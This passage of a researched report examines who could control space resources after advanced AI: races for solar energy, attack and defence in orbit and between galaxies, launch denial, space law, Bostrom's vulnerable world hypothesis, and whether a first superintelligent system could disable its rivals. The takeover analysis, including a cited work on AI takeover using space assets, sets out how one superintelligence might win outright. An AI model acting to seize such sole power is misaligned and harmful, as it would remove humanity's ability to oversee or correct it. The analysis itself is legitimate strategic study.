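Some people who study space governance divide the competition into three stages. Rivals compete first for control of Earth, then for the Sun's energy if nobody has won, and finally for other stars if power is still divided. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) notes that the speed of light eventually limits expansion to the stars, so nobody can keep growing exponentially forever. Anyone who didn't control a good part of the Sun's energy would find the stars much harder to reach.

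On this account, a country that is behind on Earth might overtake the leader by building in space first. Suppose it can invest only a tenth as much as its rival. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so if equipment in space doubles every eight months, the weaker country would draw level by starting a little over two years earlier. If the stronger country started five years late, it would need about 200 times as much equipment as the weaker country began with to catch up. It might manage that if the weaker country had begun with a few square kilometres of panels. After 15 years, it would have to match millions of square kilometres, which no launch programme could do.

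But the stronger country would have to ignore what was happening. Anyone who can build self-copying factories in space can probably build them on Earth too, and countries with that technology would race to expand wherever they could. The economy also has plenty of room to grow on Earth first. People use only about one nine-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the planet, so the economy could double many times before anyone needed a swarm. A leader might already have won by then, in which case expanding into space would only make its victory permanent.

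Secrecy could help the weaker country for a while. A few thin solar collectors beside an asteroid would look like the power supply for a mine, and companies already have reasons to put solar panels in orbit. Leicht's *Escape Velocity* describes plans for solar-powered AI data centres there, though the industry is still very young. But it would be difficult to hide the much larger research and launch effort needed for a self-copying factory.

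Some early leads in spaceflight disappeared, while others lasted. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and the first person in 1961, but the United States recovered the lead with the Moon landing in 1969, as Prospect recounts. According to New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (2023), a RAND report concluded that rivals may adapt to whoever invests first. But Phenomenal World (2026) argues that America's early dominance of satellites and the rules for them gave its companies lasting advantages. One difference is that Sputnik used up nothing the Americans needed, while useful orbits and radio frequencies are limited. Sunlight would become scarce only once a swarm of solar collectors had grown very large.

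### Is it easier to attack or defend in orbit?

A head start is worth little if rivals can destroy or seize what the leader has built. Nobody has fought over asteroids or solar collectors, but military writers have long debated satellites, and most think orbit favours the attacker. A satellite follows a predictable path and has nothing to hide behind, and every kilogram of protection takes the place of useful equipment.

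In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman cites an American missile that destroyed a failed spy satellite in 2008. The satellite was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and shooting it down cost $40 million to $60 million. Goodman estimates that, even on conservative assumptions, attacking costs a quarter as much as defending. He also compares the GPS navigation satellites, which would cost about $11.9 billion to replace, with a $420 radio that can jam a drone's GPS reception at close range. That comparison is less convincing because the radio affects only a small area and leaves the satellites unharmed.

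Goodman expects the attacker's advantage to grow. Cheaper launches and refuelling make it easier to move weapons into position, and better tracking makes satellites easier to hit. Jervis's problem of telling offensive from defensive arms is severe in space, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. In 2021 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead Chinese satellite out of the way, and an American general described the craft as a capability to be concerned about. But Goodman uses "offence-dominant" in Van Evera's weak sense, meaning that attack is easier than usual, so the trends he describes don't by themselves show that attack is cheaper than defence.

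Kleitz (2025) argues in *In Defense of Space Offense* that space itself puts defenders at a disadvantage, because they can't hide, dig in or stay close to their supplies in orbit as they can on the ground. He recommends defending by counterattacking immediately. This could deter an attack, but it would also make each side more afraid to wait in a crisis, as Kleitz partly concedes.

One argument for the defence is that losing one satellite may not matter. Townsend (2018), in *Space*, accepts that a single satellite is an easy target, but points out that its users can switch to another within moments. An attacker also has to find the right signal among many, and might hit a neutral country's satellite by mistake. Townsend counted 1,738 active satellites in 2017, and there are now more than 11,000.

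Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, uses the same 2008 missile as Goodman but gets the opposite result. He estimates that the missile cost $9.5 million and that building and launching one of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites costs $1.84 million, so the attacker spends about five times what the satellite cost. Goodman's figures for the whole 2008 operation would raise that to more than 20 times. They disagree mainly because Goodman has a large, expensive satellite in mind and Van Son a small, cheap one. Some jobs still depend on a few large satellites, including the early detection of nuclear missiles.

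A weapon that hits many satellites at once could reverse Van Son's result. At his prices, a $9.5 million weapon would need to destroy only six satellites to do so. The Space Review describes leaked documents in which Russian and Chinese planners discuss cheap "one-against-many" weapons, meant to destroy Starlink satellites faster than SpaceX can replace them. A nuclear explosion in orbit could also disable many satellites, including the attacker's own.

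Like Starlink, a finished Dyson swarm would have vast numbers of cheap collectors spread over a huge volume, so destroying a few thousand would achieve little. At the beginning, however, the project might depend on one mine, one factory and supplies from Earth. *AI takeover using space assets* argues that equipment in space is generally more vulnerable than the many overlapping systems on the ground. Defence would therefore become easier as the swarm grew, and a rival that wanted to stop it would have a strong reason to attack early, as the declining state does in Powell's model.

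Even a well-defended swarm of solar collectors could lose its sunlight if a rival placed collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the older ones. At half the distance sunlight is four times as strong, so the newcomer would need only a quarter of the area to catch the same light. Both sides could keep moving inwards until their collectors overheated. The side with the more heat-resistant design would then have the advantage, and it might not be the side that arrived first.

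### Could the leader stop others from leaving Earth?

A leader could avoid many of these fights by keeping its rivals on the ground. It could conceivably do this by filling low orbit with debris after establishing a base farther out that can survive without supplies from Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that blocking launches this way is much harder than it sounds, because a departing rocket spends only about eight minutes in the crowded region, while a satellite stays there for years.

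At present, debris would destroy about one departing rocket in two million. If a chain of accidental collisions made low orbit 500,000 times as dangerous, 78 per cent of rockets would still get through. The leader could block more rockets by releasing debris deliberately. By Forethought's worst-case formula, about 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized particles would stop 63 per cent of unshielded rockets. But rivals could add shielding, and they would probably notice the launch of thousands of tonnes of particles. The particles would also fall back to Earth, so the leader would have to keep replacing them.

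Shooting rockets down may be a more serious possibility. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* suggests that a powerful first mover might have better methods than debris, and notes that armed forces already think about destroying missiles during launch. Orbital interceptors that could do this could probably destroy civilian rockets too. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares such a system to a network of armed barriers across the world's oceans. If superintelligence made a reliable missile shield possible, the shield's owner might also be able to control who leaves the planet. A lead of a few months could then be enough to claim the whole solar system.

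### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows all states to explore and use space freely, but forbids "national appropriation" of any part of it. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers companies as well as states, and whether it covers materials already removed from the ground.

American law lets companies own what they extract in space, and so do the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States promotes to other countries. Japanese and American spacecraft have brought back asteroid samples, and few people objected when the two governments kept them. Those samples were tiny, but a company that may keep whatever it removes could take an entire asteroid piece by piece without claiming to own it.

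The treaty is even less clear about sunlight. Spacecraft already run on solar power, and no one regards this as appropriation. A swarm that blocked everyone else's sunlight might violate its guarantee of free use, but no court has considered anything like it, and the treaty gives nobody the power to enforce a ruling.

A smaller version of the problem may arise on the Moon fairly soon. The most attractive sites are near the south pole, where there is probably ice. War on the Rocks warns that the lack of clear rules could lead to a crisis as more countries and companies arrive. According to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*, the first to arrive may influence who can use the sites later.

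### Dividing space in advance

Countries could instead agree on how to divide the resources of space before anyone can take them, which is one of the routes to a singleton that Bostrom described. In *Space governance*, Moorhouse (2022) lists distributing resources fairly as one of the most important problems to work on, and thinks progress is unusually feasible now because international rules lag behind private companies.

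The best time to agree to share is while nobody knows who will lead. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of getting a head start of seven doublings. If they race, each gets half of the Sun's output on average, but one ends up with over 99 per cent and the other with less than 1. If they agree to share equally, each gets half for certain and neither has to hurry. Even a country with a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times the sunlight that now reaches Earth, so most countries should be willing to trade a chance of getting nearly everything for a guaranteed share. An actor that cared only about being stronger than its rivals would see less benefit in sharing.

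Countries would still have to choose a rule for dividing space. The United States would get about 25 per cent if the division were by economic output, 4 per cent if it were by population, and half a per cent if every member of the United Nations received the same share. Countries would also have to divide sunlight rather than regions of space, because collectors orbit the Sun and can shade one another.

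The hardest part is keeping the agreement once one country is ahead. If capacity doubled every eight months, a country that secretly started three years early would have more than 20 times its rival's capacity when the rival found out. Inspectors would therefore have to visit far more often than is usual in arms control, where the gains from cheating rarely multiply on their own. Countries might do better to own the first self-copying factories jointly, so that no country could expand without the others.

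Moorhouse also warns against settling such questions too early. A permanent division would bind later generations to a deal that today's governments made while knowing very little about what the resources could be used for. A temporary limit on how much anyone may claim would be easier to correct, but it would have to take effect before the leader was strong enough to ignore it.

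## Could settled stars and galaxies be defended?

Whoever won the race for the Sun's energy could then settle other stars, and eventually other galaxies. Whether the winner could keep them would depend on the offence-defence balance at distances that light takes years to cross. Nobody has fought a war at such distances, so arguments about defence rely on known physics and guesses about what a very advanced civilisation would build.

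In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. A different civilisation controls each galaxy, and each has already discovered all useful technology and can use the energy of all its stars. Nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can use lasers, projectiles moving at nearly the speed of light, or invasion ships. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender could survive all three using far fewer resources than the attacker would need.

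Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, retold the argument in 2026. Millidge says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. Some of his numbers are wrong, but his conclusion still holds after most of the corrections.

### Lasers

Solar collectors around a star could power an enormous laser. Millidge imagines a galaxy's lasers focusing a combined 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. The target would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the laser's light.

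Blowing Earth apart so that the pieces never fell back together would take about 2 × 10^32 joules, which the beam would deliver in about two milliseconds. Millidge says ten microseconds and Wiblin says a few microseconds. Both figures are too low by a factor of hundreds, but Earth would be destroyed either way.

The size of the mirror is a bigger problem. Even a perfect laser beam spreads out as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

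r = 1.22λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. With a wavelength of one micrometre, a 300 km spot in the next galaxy requires a mirror about 10^11 metres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggests a width of thousands of kilometres, but a 1,000 km mirror would produce a spot with a radius of 29 million km. An anonymous online review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also raises this problem, but it asks for a mirror at least a thousand times wider than its own formula requires.

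A civilisation that can surround stars with machinery might be able to build a mirror 10^11 metres wide. A laser array as wide as Earth's orbit could produce a spot with a radius of about 100 km, but the lasers would have to fill nearly all of the array's area. If they filled only 1 per cent of it, about 1 per cent of their power would reach the central spot.

Even a much wider spot could kill everyone on a planet. If an attacker divided the output of one Sun-like star among many 1,000 km mirrors and pointed them all at Earth, each spot would be 29 million km in radius, but Earth would still receive about a hundred times normal sunlight, enough to boil the oceans. The wide beam is also easier to aim. Earth moves by its own diameter every seven minutes, so a narrow beam would need a forecast of Earth's position accurate to within minutes after five million years. With the wide beam, an error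 of several days would be acceptable.

The forecast has to cover five million years because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam then takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict a star's position that far ahead, but not that of a habitat with an engine. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it will be 160 billion km from where the attacker expected, about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

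Wiblin says that anything deliberately moving "even a little" could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space. But a beam passes through the whole depth of that volume, so the attacker only has to sweep an area, and 10^35 watts can sweep a large area quickly. Suppose a pulse of 10^9 joules per square metre, enough to boil away nearly two centimetres of iron, destroys a habitat. The sweep would then take this long:

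| Area to sweep | Time at 10^35 watts |
|---|---|
| Wherever the habitat could be after changing speed by up to 1 m/s | 13 minutes |
| The same, up to 1 km/s | 25 years |
| The same, up to 10 km/s | 2,500 years |
| The whole disc of the Milky Way | 220 million years |

Small movements are therefore not enough against an attacker this powerful. But today's rockets can change velocity by several kilometres per second, and thicker walls would make the sweep take proportionally longer. If billions of habitats each moved unpredictably at such speeds, the attacker would have to sweep much of the galaxy to destroy most of them.

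Millidge also suggests hiding important equipment behind a black hole. This would work badly, because the black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and concentrates some of it in the space behind.

### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile, often called a relativistic kill vehicle, needs no explosive because its speed gives it enough energy to destroy a target. Unlike a laser beam, it can change course, so it could observe the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, select a habitat and steer towards it.

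Because it travels slower than light, a defender who sees the launch gets some warning. The time between the light of the launch and the arrival of the projectile is

(L/c)(c/v − 1)

where v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light:

| Speed | Warning from Andromeda | Warning from a star 10 light-years away | Energy per kilogram, in megatonnes of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 278,000 years | 13 months | 28 |
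| 0.99c | 25,000 years | 37 days | 131 |
| 0.999c | 2,500 years | 4 days | 459 |

Millidge and Wiblin consider only the top row and round the first figure down to 250,000 years. Travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.9c takes about 17 times as much energy and gives the defender less than a hundredth as much warning. A civilisation with a galaxy's energy could easily supply that much.

A defender that misses the launch has much less time to respond. If it first sees the projectile at Neptune's distance, it has 28 minutes before impact if the projectile is travelling at 0.9c, and 15 seconds at 0.999c. Millidge therefore wants a network of sensors reaching far outside the galaxy.

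The attacker would try to keep its projectiles cold and dark, but interstellar gas would heat them and make them easier to see. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, explain that this gas hits the front of a very fast spacecraft like a beam of charged particles. In gas with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, the beam carries about 120 kilowatts per square metre at 0.9c and 21 megawatts per square metre at 0.999c. A small projectile would absorb only part of this power because some of the particles would pass through it.

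The gas between galaxies is far thinner, so a projectile could stay colder there. But *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) finds that an extremely fast object scatters the faint microwave radiation that fills the universe, which may make it detectable from far away. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012) adds that relativistic effects make a ship easier to see if it is coming towards the observer.

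Dust is another danger to fast projectiles. At 0.9c, hitting a one-milligram grain releases as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT. Millidge suggests that defenders could spread dust along likely routes, both to damage projectiles and to make them easier for other defences to detect.

### How much does it cost to deflect one?

A defender can make a projectile miss with a small sideways push instead of destroying it. Millidge and Wiblin both think that such a push takes vastly less energy than the launch, which is true if the defender pushes the projectile at the right distance.

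Suppose a projectile with a cross-section of one square metre is heading for Earth at 0.9c, and the defender pushes it sideways with a laser. From one light-hour away, it will take about 4,000 seconds to arrive, so a sideways speed of 2.5 km/s makes it miss by 10,000 km. With a 1,000 km mirror and light pressure alone, this push takes less than a ten-thousandth of the energy used to launch the projectile. If the target were a small habitat, a 10 km miss would be enough, and the push would need only a thousandth of the energy needed to protect Earth.

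At a distance of one light-year, a much gentler push would be enough, but the beam spreads to a radius of about 12 km and nearly all of its light misses, so the push takes almost as much energy as the launch. Boiling material off the projectile's surface would push it much harder for the same energy, so a good defence might need less energy than these figures at either distance.

To hit the projectile at close range, the defender must see it when it is much farther away, because light from the projectile has to reach the defender and the laser beam then has to travel back out. If the lasers are near the target, the defender can hit a projectile one light-hour away only if it was visible from 19 light-hours away at 0.9c, or from 83 light-days away at 0.999c. Outposts farther out would help because they could fire without waiting for orders.

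The projectile can also steer back on course until the defender blinds its sensors or wrecks its engine. Millidge mentions that an attacker might send trillions or quintillions of projectiles. Launching a quintillion one-kilogram projectiles at 0.9c would take about 10^35 joules, which is what the galaxy's lasers could emit in one second. If the attacker divided them evenly among 100 billion stars, each star would face ten million. Millidge thinks a laser installation could engage hundreds or thousands per second. At a thousand per second, one installation would need nearly three hours to engage all ten million.

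An attacker could instead send most of its projectiles to a few important places. The defender's energy advantage would then help little, because the defender would run out of mirrors and time long before it ran out of energy. Missile defence on Earth has the same weakness. Against a mass attack, spreading out may protect a civilisation better than shooting down projectiles.

### Invasion fleets

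Lasers and projectiles can only destroy. An attacker that wants another galaxy's resources has to send something that can stop there and take control, which is much harder.

An attacker can use lasers at home to push a ship up to speed, but has none at the destination to slow it down. Wiblin says that the equipment for slowing down roughly doubles what the attacker has to send. Braking with a rocket could require far more. If the exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship arriving at 0.5c needs about 240 tonnes of propellant for every tonne it delivers, and one arriving at 0.9c needs about 2.5 million tonnes.

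An arriving ship could brake without propellant by using a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas in space. But the drag gives off radiation in all directions, and a rocket's exhaust would point straight at the defender, so either method would reveal the ship. Millidge expects braking to take thousands of years, which would give the defender time to attack the fleet. The ships are more fragile than projectiles, and any survivors would face a civilisation with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

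Millidge therefore expects an invasion to come only after a long bombardment, and to use small self-replicating probes rather than large ships. The probes would settle in the wreckage, copy themselves and eventually build their own lasers. If a one-tonne probe and its copies doubled their total mass every year, they would match the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, in 60 years.

Self-replication makes a nearly perfect defence inadequate. If an attacker sends a billion probes and the defender stops all but one in a million, a thousand get through, and one might be enough. The defender has to find each one while it is still small. Millidge thinks this is relatively easy in peacetime but much harder while a bombardment is destroying the sensors. If the probes establish themselves, the attacker no longer has to act on information that is millions of years old.

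### Spreading out and striking back

Millidge thinks the best protection is to have nothing worth aiming at. A cautious civilisation would take its stars apart (he calls this starlifting) and store the hydrogen in billions of mobile habitats as fuel for fusion reactors. It would keep spare factories cold and hidden, and store many copies of every mind. It would be prepared to lose anything it had to leave in a fixed place, such as machinery around the black hole at the centre of the galaxy.

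Living this way would slow some kinds of thinking, which need a lot of computing power close together because signals take time to travel. Two computers a light-hour apart need two hours to exchange a question and an answer. A superintelligence that wanted to think as fast as possible would pack its hardware densely, which would make it a conspicuous target. A civilisation would also have to spread out before it saw any signs of war, since a laser attack gives no warning.

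If the most productive structures are also the easiest to hit, a civilisation that defends itself by doing without them loses output. Millidge acknowledges this loss but doesn't estimate it. If a dispersed civilisation produced only half as much as a concentrated one, it would give up half its potential output for safety every year, even in peacetime. The threat of attack alone would cause this loss, although the potential attacker would suffer the same loss if it took the same precautions.

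Millidge and Wiblin also want defenders to keep hidden weapons for a second strike, but retaliation is a weaker deterrent between galaxies than on Earth. If Andromeda fires lasers at the Milky Way, any return fire will reach Andromeda at least five million years after the attack began. The attacker knows when to expect it and has all that time to disperse. But the attacker also has to wait five million years to see whether its first attack worked.

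### Closer rivals

The rivals in this report would all start from Earth, so their first wars in space would be fought across much less than 2.5 million light-years. Millidge thinks defence has only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, much smaller than at that distance.

In the laser calculation, the time an attack takes depends heavily on distance. If a habitat may have changed its speed by up to 1 km/s, an attacker in Andromeda with the output of a single Sun-like star would need about 6.5 billion years to sweep every place the habitat could be. From 10 light-years away, the same attacker would need 38 days, because the habitat has had only 20 years to move. At that range the defender can't rely on distance alone, but it can move faster, change course more often or build thicker walls.

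*Colder Wars* argues that attackers would have the advantage at this range and would almost certainly strike first. They can approach from any direction, a single impact can ruin a planet, and the victim may see the projectile only shortly before it arrives. Blowing up a huge projectile at the last moment wouldn't help, because fragments with the same total mass would keep coming at the same speed.

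He also thinks deterrence would fail because victims might not know whom to punish. Investigators can often trace a nuclear bomb to its maker by analysing the fallout. But an attacker could attack with a comet taken from the victim's own solar system, or a third party's, and leave no evidence of who sent it.

This attack would be hard to hide if the comet were moving very fast. Accelerating Halley's Comet to half the speed of light would take about 3 × 10^30 joules, which is more than two hours of the Sun's output. A slower comet would take far less energy, but it would need years or decades to fall from the outer solar system, giving the defender time to notice it and push it aside. Gwern accepts that telescopes and a large laser would beat any plausible fleet of spaceships. He doubts that they would beat a comet carrying its own lasers, and says it is unclear which side would win.

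*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, assumes that a civilisation that doesn't fear retaliation has little reason to destroy others, since doing so would waste resources. This assumption is less reassuring when two rivals want the same stars and the weaker one is growing.

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the plan to dismantle Mercury, answered Gwern's argument in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He agrees that a planet is an easy target, but says that a habitat makes small corrections to its orbit anyway, and a projectile might miss if the habitat is even 100 metres from its expected position. A spacecraft that manoeuvres freely is even harder to hit. Sandberg calculated that a swarm of solar collectors could use its lasers to boil away a planet many light-years away, but its operators would have no idea where to aim at such a spacecraft.

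Sandberg's defence works even against a weapon that travels at the speed of light, which no one could see coming. The spacecraft survives because it has moved since the attacker last saw it. The defence is less convincing against a projectile that can steer, and Sandberg concedes that a missile with inside information might still be dangerous. He says he hasn't worked out what the best possible missile would be.

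He thinks that which side has the advantage depends on distance. Attackers do well near Earth, where everything is close together. Spreading through the solar system makes attack harder, but better engines could later bring neighbouring stars within easy reach of each other. War may become difficult again at the scale of a galaxy. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe separates regions so quickly that they can't exchange signals, let alone fight.

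This pattern is plausible. If it holds, rivals from Earth would pass through the dangerous distances first, when each had few settlements and could lose most of them in one attack.

### Unequal sides and unknown weapons

Millidge assumes that the two galaxies have roughly equal resources and technology. The anonymous reviewer says that this makes his argument circular. That goes too far, because defence can take fewer resources than attack however much each side owns, though an attacker with enough resources can still win. If defence takes a thousandth of the resources that attack does, a civilisation with one galaxy is safe from a neighbour with ten, but perhaps not from a civilisation with several thousand, if enough of those galaxies are within range.

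A lead in technology could matter even more. Millidge says a young civilisation, still gathered around its stars, would be very vulnerable to a first strike. Humanity is an extreme case, since nearly everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. He and Wiblin are somewhat reassured that nobody has destroyed Earth, although distant telescopes could have detected life here for hundreds of millions of years.

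That is evidence against nearby aliens who attack any living planet, but it is only weak evidence against aliens who attack only technological rivals, because they may not have seen our technology yet. Observers in Andromeda would now see Earth as it was 2.5 million years ago, long before the first city.

Millidge leaves out espionage, hacking and propaganda, though he suspects that defence would win in computer security too, because modern codes are much easier to make than to break. Sandberg worries more about such attacks than about explosions. He argues an attacker who knows more about its target needs less energy. Someone who knows exactly what you believe might persuade you with a letter, while someone who knows only roughly where you are has to blow up the whole neighbourhood. If he is right, Millidge's calculations cover the less dangerous weapons. A computer virus could be sent between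 galaxies by radio using almost no resources, though it would threaten only a defender that chose to receive and run it.

Unknown physics could also change whether settled stars and galaxies can be defended. Some physicists think empty space might not be in its most stable state. If so, someone might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a change that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Other chain reactions might make stars explode. Nobody knows whether any of these attacks is possible.

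Sandberg calls vacuum decay only a local problem, because the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of its reach. But a rival close enough for a spaceship to reach is usually close enough for vacuum decay to reach too. Triggering it would be useless for taking resources, though an actor could threaten to do so, and spreading out would give no protection. Even a defender that is very hard to conquer could therefore have no defence against being destroyed.

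### Who keeps the stars?

If Millidge is right, conquering a settled galaxy would take more resources than the attacker would gain. He expects short wars where two groups of settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time, after which each galaxy would stay with whoever won it early on. Even a machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would make more by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one. An attacker might still fight out of hatred, or to stop a neighbour from doing something the attacker considered terrible. Wiblin thinks such an attacker could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating.

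The division of the universe would then depend mostly on what happens during settlement, which Wiblin estimates would take a few million years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could in principle hold them forever. They might sell or give away some, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. This is a larger claim than Millidge's, because he finds only a small advantage for the defender between neighbouring stars.

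To settle a star first, a country has to arrive first, and faster ships can overtake ones that left earlier. Suppose one country sends ships from the Sun at 0.9c, and a rival sends ships at 0.99c ten years later. The rival overtakes it 99 light-years out. The early starter is first to reach the roughly 16,000 stars within that distance, and the rival can be first to nearly all of the other 100 billion or more in the galaxy. A head start of a few years could decide who gets the Sun's energy, but it gives very little advantage in settling other stars if a rival has slightly faster ships, unless the leader can stop the rival from launching them or shoot them down as they pass.

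So there may be less reason to hurry than Wiblin's phrase "cosmic land grab" suggests. At 0.9c, crossing the Milky Way takes about 110,000 years. If everyone waited a century to improve their ships and agree on how to divide the stars, they would lose almost nothing. But one actor might not wait, and if defence is strong, the others couldn't take back what it had settled.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting who may claim resources beyond Earth, because almost everything anyone will ever use lies outside the solar system. A delay would be easiest to enforce while all possible settlers depended on launch sites on or near Earth. Once a self-replicating probe had left at close to the speed of light, nobody could call it back unless it was designed to obey, and only a faster probe could catch it.

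If settlers from Earth waited forever, aliens might take the stars instead. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) puts the chance at around 50 per cent that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if life on Earth died out or never again produced higher intelligence. The figure is a personal judgement, and no observation yet supports a more precise one. If it is roughly right, and defence is as strong as Millidge thinks, settlers from Earth who arrived after those aliens would find the best places taken and have no practical way to capture them.

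## If many actors had superintelligence, would power stay divided?

Distance and strong defences might let settled galaxies stay independent, but the first actors with superintelligence would all be on Earth, within easy reach of each other. Having more of these actors could help keep the peace, since the others could combine against an aggressor, but it could also raise the risk of disaster, since any one of them might use a weapon that nobody can stop.

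### One weapon in many hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are useful technologies and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have contained such a discovery for long. He could have asked colleagues not to publish related work, but explaining why would have spread the secret. A ban on glass would have left pieces of it everywhere. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons.

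Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no global authority can reliably stop states from endangering each other. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual, and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

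A simple calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how much the number of holders could matter. Suppose that nobody can stop a certain weapon, that a single use ends the contest, and that each actor who has it has a 0.1 per cent chance of using it in any year. If the actors decide independently, the chance that they all refrain for a century is 0.999 raised to the power of 100 times their number:

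| Actors with the weapon | Chance that all refrain for a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | practically zero |

If each holder's yearly risk of using the weapon stays constant, one holder faces the same danger over a thousand years as ten do over a century, so having fewer holders only delays the disaster. Lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling. If it halved every 20 years, ten holders would have about a 75 per cent chance of never using the weapon, but a thousand would have practically no chance.

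### Shared motives and partial defences

The assumption that the actors decide independently may be wrong in either direction. Suppose there is an even chance that superintelligent systems trained in a certain way would never use such a weapon, and an even chance that each would have a 0.2 per cent chance of using one every year. The average is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the chance of a century without any of them using one is 57 per cent with ten actors and 50 per cent with a thousand, so the disposition they share matters more than their number.

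The danger could also grow faster than the number of actors. If actors attack mainly because they fear each other, the danger depends on the number of pairs, which rises from 45 to 190 when ten actors become twenty. Their chance of getting through the century would then fall from 37 to 1.5 per cent, compared with a fall to 14 per cent if the danger only doubled. Bostrom adds that one attack can make others more likely by giving people the idea. This matters a great deal for weapons that destroy one city at a time, but makes no difference if the first attack ends everything.

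Few weapons are unstoppable. If one actor facing no defence leaves the world a 90 per cent chance of getting through the century, a thousand such actors leave it the same chance when a defence stops 99.9 per cent of attacks. If the defence stops only 90 per cent, the world still has that chance with ten actors, but almost none with a thousand. So a defence that works well enough among a few governments may be useless once everybody has the weapon.

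Making people less violent would do little to reduce the risk from such weapons. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of people willing to use them, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows whether it would take one user or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. If the threshold could lie anywhere within three to six powers of ten, halving the number of willing users, a change of 0.3 powers of ten, would bring that number below the threshold only 5 to 10 per cent of the time.

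A disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does so. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt enough people. Many competing AI developers would be in a similar position if each saved a little money on safety.

If only a few states had superintelligence, the main danger would be a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first. Ordinary governments might then attack out of fear, but improving relations between a few governments is much easier than changing the minds of thousands of unknown fanatics. As Bostrom says, the security dilemma would be far less alarming between rivals who felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

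His general remedies are policing that can stop any small group in time and global governance that can restrain states. Both would take power away from individual actors. If the hypothesis is true, a world of fully independent superintelligent actors would end either in devastation or under an authority able to restrain them all, which could be a treaty organisation rather than a conqueror.

### Would the second actor have time to defend itself?

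Power might never be divided in the first place if the first superintelligent system disabled the others before they were ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one system or several would shape the future the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first system prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first system wins outright if

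attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. If an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defence takes five and the lag is six days, the defence is ready on day eleven, one day too late. The defender was twice as fast as the attacker and still lost. How long the systems take to become powerful enough to attack or defend doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

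Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that the lag and the defence time are both likely to be longer than the attack time, which would mean one winner. In one of their examples, someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. In another, the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the chance is only 0.3 per cent. That low figure depends on knowing the times quite precisely, and the chance would rise to about 20 per cent if the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were 10 instead of 3.

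The model also assumes that an attack on an unprepared rival always succeeds and that a prepared defence always works. The discussion of nuclear forces showed that neither assumption is safe.

### Making attack a bad choice

Divided power could last if attacking were against the interest of everyone able to do it. Suppose that a successful attack gains the attacker G, a failed one costs it P, and rivals detect and defeat the attack with probability q. Attacking pays on average only if

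(1 − q)G > qP

If an attacker would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, attacking is a bad choice whenever its rivals have more than a 10 per cent chance of stopping it.

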